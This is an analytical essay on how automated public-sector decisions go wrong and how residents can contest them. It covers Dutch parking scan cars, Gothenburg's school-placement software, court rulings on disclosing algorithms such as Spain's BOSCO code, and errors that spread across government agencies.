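The top row is a reasonable measure of how well the cameras and reviewers work. For redress, 9.1 per cent is the better figure, because it covers everyone who received a fine they didn't legally owe. Fines cancelled out of leniency are a separate category, since those drivers owed the money. Some cancelled fines also led to new ones, because the city redirects a rental company's fine to the customer.

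The share of fines that motorists contest is similar from city to city. It was 17.7 per cent in both Amsterdam in 2025 and Rotterdam in 2023, and Gemeente Dordrecht's *Kostenonderbouwing NHA 2026* budgets for 19.5 per cent. Success rates vary much more. According to the magazine LINDA., the broadcaster NOS found that Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75 per cent of objections, Amsterdam 66 per cent and The Hague 37 per cent. The Hague may issue more accurate fines, or it may be less forgiving. A city that refused more objections would look more accurate by the data protection authority's method, even if it issued exactly the same fines.

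In England, independent adjudicators hear appeals, which makes leniency less important. Fewer than one in 100 council parking penalties reach them, and motorists win roughly half of those appeals. These figures can't be compared directly with Amsterdam's 11 per cent, because English councils settle most disputes before an adjudicator sees them. Dutch appeals to court would be a closer comparison.

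### Who doesn't object

Drivers in Amsterdam left more than four in five fines uncontested. Most of those who didn't object presumably hadn't paid and knew it. Others may have had good grounds to object but didn't, and the two groups look identical in the city's records.

Rotterdam's figures by neighbourhood show how hard it is to tell them apart. A Labour councillor worried that extending paid parking in the south of the city was driving up costs for people there. Gemeente Rotterdam's reply, *Betaald parkeren in Zuid eerlijk systeem of boetecircus* (2025), lists fines and objections for four areas where paid parking began during 2024. Drivers contested about 27 per cent of fines in Wielewaal, 12 per cent in Pendrecht, 11 per cent in Zuidwijk and 5 per cent in Lombardijen, compared with 16.6 per cent across the city.

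The low figure in Lombardijen could mean that the fines there were unusually accurate, or that people were less likely to object to wrong ones. The city can't tell which, because it doesn't record the grounds of objections by area. Many of the fines go to visitors, so the figures aren't a reliable guide to whether residents object.

Some wronged motorists are likely to give up on objecting, or never to start. A letter that arrives only in a digital mailbox is easy to miss. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that NOS found people who receive their fines only this way get twice as many payment reminders, and the National Ombudsman wants cities to send every fine by post. The authority also says that about 2.5 million people in the Netherlands have difficulty reading, and often with digital services too. They are more likely to enter a wrong plate in a parking app, and may also find it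 harder to write the objection that would correct the mistake.

Holders of a disabled parking card face a similar double burden. The card belongs to a person, not a car, and sits behind the windscreen, where the official looking at the photographs may miss it. An app now lets holders link their card to up to three number plates, but they need a digital identity to use it.

The letters also don't help people to recognise a mistake. Most of the nine cities left out the scan car's role and didn't tell motorists they could request the photographs. A driver who was carrying boxes into a house would need those photographs to see that the official had only a picture of an empty car.

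The interior minister considers the procedure accessible enough. In answers to parliament, Heerma (2026), in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, wrote that motorists can always object, by letter if they prefer, and that the city refunds anyone who wins. That is a fair answer for people who object, but it doesn't help a driver who paid a wrong fine because objecting seemed like more trouble than paying €80.

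### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Officials reviewed all of these fines before the cities issued them, so human review misses some errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suspects automation bias, the tendency to assume that a program is right and check its results less carefully. Employers set no time limit for each decision, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that reviewers get through dozens of images a minute. If a reviewer checked 40 images a minute and each car had eight photographs, as in Rotterdam, the reviewer would spend 12 seconds on each car.

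Since the third quarter of 2023, Rotterdam has sent a sample of about 20 per cent of its reviewers' decisions to a second employee, who repeats the assessment. According to Karremans, the second employee corrects 1.5 per cent of them. For every 1,000 decisions rechecked, that means about 11 fines dropped and four added.

This correction rate is very low compared with the 12.8 per cent of fines that the city cancelled after objections, even allowing for the decisions not to fine in the sample. The most likely explanation is that an official who checks the screen again can't see a payment under another plate, a rental contract or a delivery note, which the owner has to supply. Two officials who agree about a photograph may therefore both be wrong, so a city shouldn't treat their agreement as proof of accuracy.

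Experiments elsewhere suggest that officials are less deferential to software than the term "automation bias" implies. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction alongside evidence that contradicted it, and were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

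*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made a program display wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

In both studies, people had information that didn't come from the program. The hotline staff, for example, knew what the caller had told them. A parking official in an office has little besides the photographs and the register, so even a conscientious one may fine someone who is unloading. Extra information can help her catch some errors, such as a misread plate, if the screen shows that the plate belongs to a red Volvo and the photograph shows a blue Fiat.

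Officials' attention also matters, and Karremans conceded that an official should have noticed when people were visibly getting in or out of a car. In 2023 Rotterdam began showing easily confused characters larger and in another colour, but a year later the results were still below expectations.

An officer who walks to the car can see far more, such as an open boot, a disabled card or a driver returning from the ticket machine. The Dutch cities that always send an officer have the most promising form of human review, but they lose much of the efficiency they bought scan cars for. Even an officer at the car can't see that a driver paid under the wrong plate, so residents of these cities will still sometimes need to object.

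### Paying while the objection is pending

In January 2025, seven of the nine cities required motorists to pay while the city considered their objection, though a few changed this later in the year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lists payment deadlines for six cities, ranging from 14 to 30 days. The two largest cities, which issue the most fines per resident, have the shortest deadlines, at 14 and 17 days, although motorists there have six weeks to object.

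The two-week minimum comes from a tax collection act of 1990. The government had proposed ten days because it assumed such bills would go almost entirely to businesses, but members of parliament thought that was too short for someone who disagreed with an inspector. Neither considered camera cars that send out hundreds of thousands of bills. For an ordinary Dutch traffic fine, which has a different legal basis, the deadline is eight weeks.

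Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) allows officers to clamp a Dutch car once its plate has five unpaid parking fines. The data protection authority describes one large city where the owner of a clamped car has 24 hours to pay every outstanding fine plus €158 for the release, and cannot pay in instalments. After that, the city tows the car for another €461. Someone who got five fines in a single day and missed the letters could owe about €1,000 within three weeks, even if the fines were wrong.

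### When one error produces a stack of fines

Scan cars make repeated fines, even five in a day, more likely. An officer on foot came round less often and left a ticket under the wiper, so the driver knew about it the same day. A scan car can pass several times a week and its letters take days, so a driver can be fined again before the first letter arrives. In one case the authority describes, a resident had told the city about a new number plate, but the city failed to store it properly. The resident got nine fines and a wheel clamp in a short time, and had to contest every wrong fine.

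Some cities use what the authority calls a circuit breaker, an automatic limit on repeated fines for one plate. Five of the nine cities had one in January 2025, three had none and one gave an unclear answer. The table shows how some of these rules would affect a resident whose permit is missing from the register because of the city's mistake. It assumes that she leaves her car in the same place for 14 days, a scan car passes at least once a day, each fine costs €78.80 and nothing except the rule stops the fines.

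| Rule | Fines in 14 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At most three in two weeks, then an investigation | 3 | €236 |
| One, then none for three days, then one a day | 11 | €867 |
| At most one a day | 14 | €1,103 |
| No limit | At least 14 | At least €1,103 |

A limit of one fine a day hardly protects her if the car passes once a day. The city with the rule in the second row also contacts the owner when the daily fines resume, which should reduce the total. Another large city allows up to five fines a day in different places, though it watches for permit holders who get three in a week. The authority objects that other drivers could still get 15 fines in under three days. It recommends setting the limit by the total harm a driver could suffer before someone at the city intervenes.

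Since May 2024, Rotterdam has held back new fines when too many accumulate on one licence plate within a set number of days. Staff review these fines and, where possible, phone the driver to find out what is going on. If a driver has already received several fines and objects, the city usually upholds only one or a few.

The phone call is the better safeguard because it reaches drivers who would never have objected, but it won't help someone with a single wrong fine. For such cases, some parking companies offer a "night run", a second check of the register after the day's data have arrived. Aichinger (2026), in *Digital unterstützte Parkraumkontrolle*, a guide for German local authorities, warns that payments from ticket machines and apps can reach the register late, and that cities must allow for this before they start proceedings. German cities are only now starting to use scan cars widely,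 after a national law in May 2026 gave them a common legal basis.

### The data that would settle the question

A city could estimate how many wronged motorists never object by auditing a random sample of uncontested fines. In 2024, Gemeente Rotterdam issued 584,672 fines and received 97,364 objections, which left about 487,000 fines uncontested. It upheld roughly 62,000 of the objections, and some were still pending.

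Suppose the city drew 1,000 of the uncontested fines at random and found that it would have cancelled 30 of them if the drivers had objected. This would be 3 per cent, or about 14,600 fines across the city, with a margin of error from roughly 9,500 to 20,000. Around four in five drivers with a good case would then have objected, and the objection procedure would be working fairly well. If the city found 150 such fines instead, the total would be about 73,000, and more than half of the drivers with a good case would have paid without objecting.

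The audit would be cheap. Rotterdam employs the equivalent of about 25 full-time staff to handle objections, at a cost of €1.9 million in 2024, or about €20 per objection. Even if auditing a fine took five times as long as handling an objection, auditing 1,000 fines would cost around €100,000. The city spends only about 5 per cent of its parking-fine revenue on handling objections, so it could afford the audit.

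Rotterdam's second reviewers show that the auditors would have to do more than look at the photographs again. They could search for payments under similar plates or in neighbouring zones, and ask the owners what happened. Some owners would falsely claim to have been unloading, and others would have forgotten, so the auditors would need to ask within a few weeks and request some evidence.

Another useful test would be to send an officer straight away to a random sample of the cars that the software flags. The officer would record what she saw, while a colleague in the office decided from the photographs without knowing her answer. Comparing their answers would show how many wrong fines come from reviewing cases remotely, which neither objections nor a second review of the photographs can measure.

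Cities would also have to sort cancelled fines into the same categories. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether The Hague's 37 per cent reflects better enforcement or a stricter attitude to typing errors. No national body seems likely to arrange this soon. Heerma told parliament that scan cars are a local matter and that he doesn't know which municipalities use them. An official note to the minister, Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (2026), adds that judging their use is not the cabinet's role.

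Parking fines are probably among the easier decisions to contest, because drivers know where they were and often have a receipt. A smaller share of wronged residents is likely to object to decisions about school places and risk scores, so a city that counts only objections will know even less about its mistakes there.

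## Whether a resident can prove that the system was wrong

A motorist can often win with a receipt, but parents who contest a school place have no comparable evidence. In Gothenburg, Sweden, software assigned children to the wrong schools in 2020. Charlotta Kronblad, a mother and researcher, sued the city and lost because she couldn't prove how the software worked. She describes the case in *Algorithmic Rule*, a book edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). She writes as the claimant, but the city's auditors confirmed much of what she had alleged.

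### The Gothenburg placements of April 2020

Gothenburg's administrators allocated school places by hand, with spreadsheets, until the city switched to allocation software in 2020. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* reports that the 2020 round covered about 12,000 pupils. The city posted the results online at four in the afternoon on 30 April, just before a long weekend.

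The children in Kronblad's son's class had places at eight different lower secondary schools. Four children from one block had places at four different schools. About a hundred children from the Majorna district were to attend school in Lindholmen, which is close by on the map but across a large river. They would need a tram, a bus and a boat to get there.

Under the Swedish Education Act, a city must place a child at the school the parents choose, unless this would override another child's justified claim to a school near home. Kronblad writes that if a city uses distance to settle such conflicts, it has to measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured in a straight line. Even correct distances wouldn't have justified every refusal, since Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court had ruled in *HFD 2015 ref 50* that a city can't override parents' choice merely to favour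 the children who live nearest.

In early summer the city admitted that it had also ignored its own limit of eight kilometres between home and school. It offered a remedy to the 450 children it had placed further away, who made up fewer than 4 per cent of the pupils in the round. It made no such offer to children placed at the wrong school within the limit.

Nobody has a reliable count of the wrong placements. Kronblad writes in one passage that hundreds of children stayed at schools the software had assigned by mistake, and in another that the city placed thousands wrongly.

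### Why one wrong placement displaces another child

In an invented example, Ada, Ben and Cleo all live south of a river and want to attend South School, which has two places left, so one of them has to go to North School on the opposite bank. The city gives priority to the children for whom North School would add the most distance. Stockholm uses a similar rule and measures distance along footpaths and cycle paths. The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* calls this rule relative proximity.

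| Child | Extra distance to North School in a straight line | Extra distance on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 km | 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 km |
| Ben | 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6 km | 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0 km |
| Cleo | 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 km | 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.8 km |

Ben and Ada should get places at South School because missing out would add the most to their walks. Cleo lives near the bridge and can walk to North School in 2.9 kilometres. But in a straight line, North School is almost as close to Ada as South School, because it is just across the water. The software therefore gives Ada's place to Cleo, and Ada has to walk 4.8 kilometres to North School.

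Cleo's parents got the school they wanted and won't complain. Ada's parents can see that the walk is absurd, but they can't show that she should have ranked above Cleo unless they know where Cleo lives. If they win anyway, the city must either move Cleo or find a third place at South School. In a real city, correcting one placement usually affects more children, because Ada may have taken a place that a child on the north bank needed.

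### The lawsuit about the whole system

In May 2020 Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole decision-making process, including the code. She didn't ask for a different school for her son, because that would have left the fault in place for everyone else, and she thought it unfair that only children whose parents knew how to appeal should benefit. If she had won, the city would have had to allocate all the places again.

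She argued that the software had made the decisions by itself, which the law didn't yet allow in Swedish municipalities. She also argued that it had used straight-line distances and neglected parents' preferences. As evidence, she submitted statistics on the actual placements, from which she inferred how the program must work. She had asked the city for the algorithm several times. The city neither supplied it nor issued a formal refusal, which she could have appealed.

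The city replied that it had done its best to respect parents' wishes and that the software had only supported its staff. According to Kronblad, the city submitted no evidence for this. The court held that because the parties disagreed about the facts, she had to "prove that the placement decisions were made by computer software" and not by officials. It found her statistics insufficient and did not ask the city for the algorithm.

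Kronblad appealed, arguing that the court should have investigated further and that the burden of proof should have passed to the only party with access to the evidence. The administrative court of appeal and the Supreme Administrative Court both refused her leave to appeal, and no court ever examined the program. She had sent the Supreme Administrative Court the auditors' findings before it refused, but it sent a standard reply without reasons.

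Swedish law did not require this result. In a legality review the claimant normally has to show that the decision was unlawful, but a 2010 precedent allows the burden to shift to the municipality, which must be able to account for the basis of its decision. The same Gothenburg court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, cited that precedent in *Mål nr 3602-24* (2024). However, judges apply their own duty to investigate extremely narrowly in these cases, according to *Den kommunala kompetensen och möjligheterna till laglighetsprövning*, a set of lecture slides on municipal law.

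A resident fighting a demand for money is in a stronger position. The Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) confirmed in *HFD 2024 ref. 62* (2024) that an authority reclaiming a payment must prove that the conditions for doing so are met. In a later judgment (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen, 2025), it added that the social insurance agency has the main responsibility for gathering the evidence in such cases. Neither rule helps parents who contest a school place.

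### What the auditors found

The city's auditors published their findings in March 2021. They gave the school committee the most severe criticism they could but still recommended discharging it from liability, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021).

According to Kronblad's summary of the main findings, the school authority ignored warnings from head teachers and the software's developers about the straight-line distances. Some schools were in the system under the wrong address. Staff made only a few spot checks before publishing the results. They should have referred decisions that went against parents' wishes to a supervisor but didn't, so the person who formally made those decisions had never seen them.

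The authority had avoided a fuller check partly because it feared that administrators might be tempted to change individual results. This fear may have had some basis, as Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that an external review found improper influence by parents, managers and politicians. But a city can protect its staff from pressure and still check whether its school placements require a hundred children to cross a river.

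The auditors succeeded where Kronblad had failed because they could examine the school authority from the inside, and no one could defeat them by denying a fact without producing evidence. But their report came too late for the 2020 school year and could not annul any placements.

*When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms*, a 2024 study by Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring, traced the failure to people and institutions that did not examine the program. The school authority avoided information that suggested a problem, then withheld information from parents and politicians. The court applied its usual rules of evidence, as if an official had made each decision. The three researchers concluded that the institutions had made a simple program opaque, which Kronblad compares to wrapping a white box in black paper.

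Kronblad lost the case and co-wrote the study, so her view of the judges is hardly neutral. The audit provides good evidence for her explanation of the school authority's conduct. Her claim that outdated law caused the injustice is less convincing, because the 2010 precedent would have let the court ask the city to back up its defence.

Her proposals go further than that precedent. She wants to reverse the burden of proof in cases about algorithms, so that an authority has to show that the system it uses is lawful. She also wants courts to be able to review the code itself, not only individual decisions. In April 2026 she told the story in a newspaper article, QOSHE's *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026).

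### A family that didn't need the code

Parents can win in the same court if they can prove one fact themselves. In the 2024 case that cited the precedent, a couple wanted their younger son to attend the school where his brother was in the third year. Gothenburg's rules gave priority first to children with older siblings at the school, then to those who lived nearby. The city said in its defence that it had first given places to 21 other children under a "guaranteed place" rule.

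The couple didn't have to prove how the software worked, because the city had told the court. Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg found no such first criterion in the city's rules and annulled the decision. It had no power to give the boy a place instead. On the same day, in *Mål nr 3393-24* (2024), the court annulled another child's placement but dismissed the request for a place at a named school.

Kronblad might therefore have had a better chance with an individual case, at least if it had led the city to explain how it ranked her son. But the court would have annulled only one placement instead of all 12,000. The smaller remedy might also have made it easier for the court to rule against the city, since annulling a whole year's placements shortly before the autumn term would have left every family without a school for their child.

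She would need a different argument today, because Swedish municipalities may now automate decisions and proving that software made the decision would not help her. She would have to show that the software broke the Education Act or the city's own rules. This is closer to what parents want to know, but it requires more evidence about the program.

### Courts that ordered disclosure

Courts elsewhere have required authorities to disclose how their systems work. In the Netherlands, environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms near protected nature areas. The authorities had relied on AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on those areas, and the groups said they couldn't check its results. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and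 on its own initiative. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the parties would not be on an equal footing and judges could not properly review the permits.

The Dutch Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to property valuation in August 2018. A homeowner contesting a municipality's valuation wanted to see the data behind it. The court held that when a decision comes wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must let the owner see and check the choices, data and assumptions used. It observed that the program may otherwise be a "black box" to the owner. A Dutch homeowner has two things that Kronblad lacked: access to the underlying information and an opponent that must prove its valuation in court.

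In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a motorist who faced a fine and a one-month driving ban based on a speed camera measurement. He had asked for the camera's raw measurement data, among other records that the authority held but had not put in his case file. The lower courts refused because he had not pointed to a specific fault in the measurement, which he could hardly have found without the data. The Constitutional Court held that this refusal breached his right to a fair trial and sent the case back.

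German judges may still presume that an approved type of camera measures correctly, and need to investigate only if there are concrete signs of an error. But the motorist must be able to look for those signs in the camera's data, provided he asks in time and the data are relevant to his defence. This is a sensible compromise for mass fines, because the authority needn't prove in every case that its cameras work. Its weakness is that the motorist can see only data that exist. In 2023 the court turned away a complaint from a motorist who argued that cameras must store their raw data.

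### The BOSCO source code

Unlike the Dutch and German rulings, the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, September 2025) required the handover of source code, the instructions that programmers write. The case was about BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. The company enters the applicant's details, and the program reports that she qualifies, that she doesn't, or that the check couldn't be completed. It gives no reasons when she doesn't qualify.

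In September 2018 Civio, a foundation that scrutinises public institutions, requested BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of the program's functions and a set of test cases, which listed types of applicant and how the program should respond to each.

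Civio kept pressing for the code. It said BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules didn't require, and that the code would show whether there were other errors. Two courts ruled against it. When Civio took the case to the Supreme Court, its *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) accused the government of using intellectual property "as an excuse".

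The Supreme Court ordered the ministry to hand over the code. It held that a description of what the program does cannot show exactly whether its instructions match the law. The judges gave weight to the discount's purpose of protecting poor households and to the repetition of errors in automated systems. They also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs.

The court based its ruling on the public's right to information, not on the rights of a party to a dispute. Civio therefore didn't need to find an applicant whom BOSCO had refused, and an association could make the same kind of request about a Spanish city's software. But the judgment came seven years after the request, which is too long for a widow who has a few weeks to complain about a refusal.

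### The authorities' reasons for secrecy

The Spanish government argued that the program was its intellectual property. The Tribunal Supremo replied that this protection exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that these aims matter less when the state writes a program to carry out its own duties. The court suggested that the ministry could require recipients to keep the code confidential or use it only for a stated purpose.

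A private supplier has a better claim to secrecy, because a competitor might copy its work. But cities choose their suppliers and can agree on disclosure terms in the contract. Since 2019, Italy's Council of State has refused to accept a supplier's confidentiality as a reason for secrecy. The EU ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires a court or data protection authority to weigh trade secrets case by case.

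Security is a more serious concern. Government specialists warned that attackers could study BOSCO's code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach linked databases, which record sensitive details including disabilities and whether someone is a victim of gender-based violence. The court accepted that publication increases the risk. But it reasoned that this is true of any program, so if the added risk were enough to justify withholding code, nobody could ever obtain a public body's code. It added that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 tracing app.

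The court is right to reject a blanket exception, and the security risk varies considerably between systems. BOSCO is in constant use and connects to tax and social security records, whereas a school placement program may run once a year on a computer that needs no outside connection. Civio had also offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, which would have left out most of what an attacker wants.

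Personal data are a bigger problem in cases like Gothenburg's. The code contains none, but Ada's parents can't check her rank without information about Ben and Cleo. A city could give the parents the other children's distances without names or addresses. In a small neighbourhood people might still work out who lives 1.1 kilometres from the school, so it may be better to let an independent person check the ranking.

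Some authorities also fear that people will cheat if they know the rules. That may justify keeping parts of a fraud score secret, but the argument makes little sense for school places or the electricity discount, where public rules set out the criteria and families are supposed to know them.

### Whether source code helps a layperson

The Spanish government argued that an applicant who disagrees with a refusal has to show that she meets the legal conditions, not that BOSCO malfunctioned. A widow can do this with her pension papers, and several hundred pages of code would not help her. This argument deserves more attention than the government's others, but it is weaker than it looks because BOSCO doesn't show her which condition she failed. Adding a one-sentence reason to the refusal would fix that more easily than disclosing the code.

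Ada's parents can't use this shortcut, since no document proves that a child is entitled to one of two places. They need to know the ranking rule and how the city applied it. They wouldn't need the code if the city truthfully told them that it had measured distance in a straight line, because anyone who has seen the river can understand what is wrong with that.

Residents need to see the code when the official description of the system may be wrong. Gothenburg's written rules required walking distances, so a summary of those rules would not have revealed the error. Someone who could read the code, or measure the distances it produced, would have found it quickly. Few parents can do this alone, but an association or a lawyer with a technical adviser can, and people who never read the code then benefit too.

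Vinge and Fjaestad point out that even experts can't review millions of lines of code. They suggest permanent algorithm auditors, modelled on the auditors who check company accounts. Civio reported the errors about widows and large families before it had won access to the code, which suggests that people can discover a good deal without it.

### Burden of proof, experts or test results

Kronblad's reversed burden of proof is the easiest remedy for the person who complains. If it had applied in 2020, the city would have lost unless it showed that its staff had made the decisions or that the program followed the law. Cities would have a strong incentive to test their software and keep records. But reversing the burden doesn't clarify the facts. A city with poor records would lose cases in which the child was in the right school, and another family might be harmed as a result.

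A partial shift would reduce that risk. The resident would first have to present facts that suggest an error, such as a cluster of children sent across a river, and the city would then have to explain them. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a 1989 pay discrimination case about the Danish company Danfoss, whose employees could not tell how it had calculated their individual supplements. The court held that if women showed that they earned less on average than men across a relatively large group, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. Kronblad's statistics were much the same kind of evidence.

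A court-appointed expert can find out what happened. The expert can read confidential code and other children's data without passing them to the parents, which answers most objections about secrecy. Dutch administrative courts already use an independent foundation, STAB, for technical questions in environmental cases. But experts are expensive and take time. A judge is unlikely to appoint one over a €70 parking fine, and a school year may be half over before the report arrives. Experts are better suited to a challenge to a whole system, where one report can serve thousands of families.

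Published test results would help before anyone goes to court. For BOSCO, the transparency council ordered their release in 2019, more than six years before the Supreme Court ordered the release of the code. But an authority may test only the cases it has thought of. If the programmers have misunderstood the rule on widows, they may write the same mistake into the expected answer, and the program will pass the test.

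The remedy is to let outsiders propose test cases. A counsellor could ask what result BOSCO gives for a widow on a minimum pension and compare it with the law. Parents could ask the city to rerun the placements with walking distances and report how many children would change schools. Neither request would require programming skills. A city could reasonably limit the number of tests, and could refuse tests of a fraud score if people might use the results to avoid detection.

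For most city decisions, it seems best to start by giving residents test results and the right to propose cases for testing, then to shift part of the burden of proof to the city if it refuses to run a test or can't explain the result. Courts could reserve experts for disputes about a whole system. This is a judgement based on incentives and cost, because there is little evidence so far on which remedy uncovers the most errors.

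Researchers could get such evidence from mock cases. They might take 60 old files on school places and valuations, plant an error in half of them, and give them to lawyers or counsellors who don't know which files have errors. One group would get the source code, another an expert's report, another the right to run tests, and a fourth only a shifted burden of proof. Retired judges would decide the cases. The researchers would count the errors that each group proved, the sound decisions that the judges annulled, and the hours and money spent. Shifting the burden of proof would look much less attractive if it led judges to annul 20 of the 30 sound decisions as well as 28 of the 30 faulty ones.

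Gothenburg could provide a real case if it still has the data from 2020. The city would need to rerun the school placements with walking distances, correct school addresses and parents' preferences in the right order, then count how many children end up at a different school. The count would show whether the software misplaced hundreds of children or thousands, and whether the statistics that the court found insufficient were right.

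## Who must correct a decision made by several agencies

Kronblad knew whom to sue because Gothenburg both ran the placement software and made the decisions. Many residents instead face a chain decision, which relies on data or decisions from other agencies. If a benefit office cuts a woman's payment because of an address in another agency's register, both agencies can truthfully deny responsibility, the office because it applied the rules correctly to the data it received and the other agency because it didn't cut her payment.

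### How an error moves from one agency to the next

Marlies van Eck's *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (2019) summarises her 2018 dissertation. She defines an automated chain decision as one that a system makes without direct human involvement, that depends on data other agencies have processed, and that influences a decision elsewhere. She studied two Dutch national agencies and excluded fines and other punishments.

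One of them, the Social Insurance Bank, pays child benefit. After parents register a first birth with their municipality, the bank receives the data and sends them a link to an application form. It decides 77 per cent of applications automatically. The tax administration's benefits office pays some families an additional child budget, but only if they receive child benefit. If the bank wrongly refuses child benefit, the family also loses the child budget, even though the benefits office never looked at the reasons for the refusal.

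The other agency, the tax administration, sets each person's official income, largely from employers' payroll data, and many other authorities must use that figure. The software marks some tax returns as hard cases for staff, but van Eck found that staff examined only some of these, chosen mostly for fraud risk. An odd figure that harms only the taxpayer may therefore go unchecked.

Objections worked fairly well within each agency, since an employee nearly always looked at the case, but correcting related decisions at other agencies was more difficult. When a Dutch court annuls a decision, the law treats it as if it had never existed. The Social Insurance Bank could easily pay child benefit retroactively after such a ruling. Agencies that had based their own decisions on the annulled one found retroactive correction harder, and some might avoid revising those decisions for fear of unforeseen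 effects in their IT systems. Agencies also did not regard the consequences elsewhere as their responsibility.

Van Eck's study shows how this happens but not how often, and municipal systems may differ from the two she examined. Knops (2018), then junior interior minister, told parliament that he agreed chain decisions were complex, and that citizens should not suffer because the government chose to use computers. In a later interview with Radboud Recharge, *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*, van Eck said people had long been unwilling to admit how much government systems depended on one another.

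### One wrong address and five decisions

Suppose two women called Anna Visser live in the same Dutch city. On 2 March one of them reports a move to a flat where another adult already lives, and a clerk changes the wrong record. The other Ms Visser hasn't moved, but the municipal population register now lists her in that flat. The register automatically sends the new address to other agencies, which act on it.

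| Decision | Who made it | Her deadline | Highest court for such cases | What that body can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: new address | City population office | None for requesting a correction; six weeks to object to a refusal | Council of State | An Anna Visser reported a move |
| 9 March: benefit cut by €400 a month | Regional benefit office | 20 April | Central Appeals Tribunal | The register lists another adult at her address |
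| 18 March: housing allowance of €300 a month stopped | National allowances office | 29 April | Council of State | She isn't registered at the home she rents |
| 23 March: parking permit withdrawn | Contractor, for the city | 4 May | Council of State | She is registered outside the permit zone |
| 25–27 March: three parking fines of €78.80 | Contractor, for the city | 6–8 May | Supreme Court | The parking register shows no permit |

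The deadlines apply to objections made to the body concerned. If it rejects her objection, she can appeal to a district court in each case. Further appeals in social security cases go to the Central Appeals Tribunal, while those over parking fines, which are legally taxes, go to a court of appeal and then the Supreme Court.

All the letters go to the other flat, and Ms Visser doesn't see them until 22 April, two days after the deadline for objecting to the benefit cut. Dutch law excuses a late objection if the delay wasn't the resident's fault. A misaddressed letter is a strong excuse, but she has to show that the delay wasn't her fault before anyone considers her objection to the cut.

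She also needs different evidence for different bodies. Social assistance depends by law on where she actually lives, so her energy bills could persuade the benefit office even before the city corrects the register. The housing allowance depends on registration, so she will probably need the correction first. She should object to all the decisions at once and ask the allowances office to wait for the city's decision.

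Residents can also ask the city to mark the address as under investigation, which releases Dutch authorities from their normal duty to use the address in the population register. An official at another agency who seriously doubts an address must report this to the city, but a program that simply receives the address will not make such a report.

On 6 May the city corrects the record. By then Ms Visser has missed €800 in benefit and €600 in housing allowance, and the fines come to €236. The corrected address should help with future payments, but it doesn't cancel the earlier decisions. The benefit office, the allowances office and the parking contractor must each revise its own decisions.

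### The man with 1,737 vehicles

In a more serious real case from the Netherlands, Steven Romet told the police in November 1995 that someone had stolen his driving licence. Over the next 16 months the national vehicle agency registered 1,737 vehicles in his name, apparently because people presented the stolen licence. The European Court of Human Rights describes what followed in *Case of Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012).

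The tax administration sent him vehicle tax bills. Prosecutors pursued him for uninsured cars and fined him for other people's traffic offences, and he spent time in detention because he hadn't paid. A guarantee fund held him liable for damage some of the vehicles had caused. He also lost his welfare benefits because somebody with so many vehicles seemed to have ample means.

In 2004 Romet asked the vehicle agency to cancel the registrations retroactively. The agency cancelled the 240 still in his name, but only from that day on. It argued that a retroactive change would make the register less reliable and would interfere with the powers of the prosecution service and the tax administration, since it could affect the legality of decisions they had based on the register. The Dutch courts accepted the agency's policy.

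The agency's argument has some merit. Insurers and police officers need a reliable record of who the registered keeper was on a given day, and a register is less useful for that if its past entries can be changed. But the agency could have kept the original entry and added a note that a fraudster had made it. That would have preserved the history and allowed the prosecutors and the tax administration to reconsider their decisions.

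The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Romet's favour, but on narrower grounds than the authorities' refusal to correct past records. It held that once he had reported his licence stolen, the authorities could no longer claim not to know that someone else had it. They should have invalidated it quickly, and by failing to do so they breached his right to respect for private life. Since 2006, a Dutch licence has become invalid as soon as the holder reports it missing.

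Dommering (2013), in *Annotatie bij EHRM 14 februari 2012 (Romet/Nederland)*, describes the ruling as a finding that the Netherlands did too little to prevent such fraud or undo its effects. The court's reasoning supports the point about prevention much more clearly than the point about undoing the effects. The court didn't order the Netherlands to cancel the old registrations or fines, and it didn't say which authority should have done so.

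Romet received €9,000 for distress. The court rejected his claim for nearly €84,000 in lost benefits because he supplied no documents to support it. It also dismissed his complaint about detention, partly because he could have contested each fine on the ground that someone had used the vehicle against his will. Each procedure was adequate in principle when looked at separately, but with 1,737 vehicles in his name, Romet would have had to use these procedures an enormous number of times.

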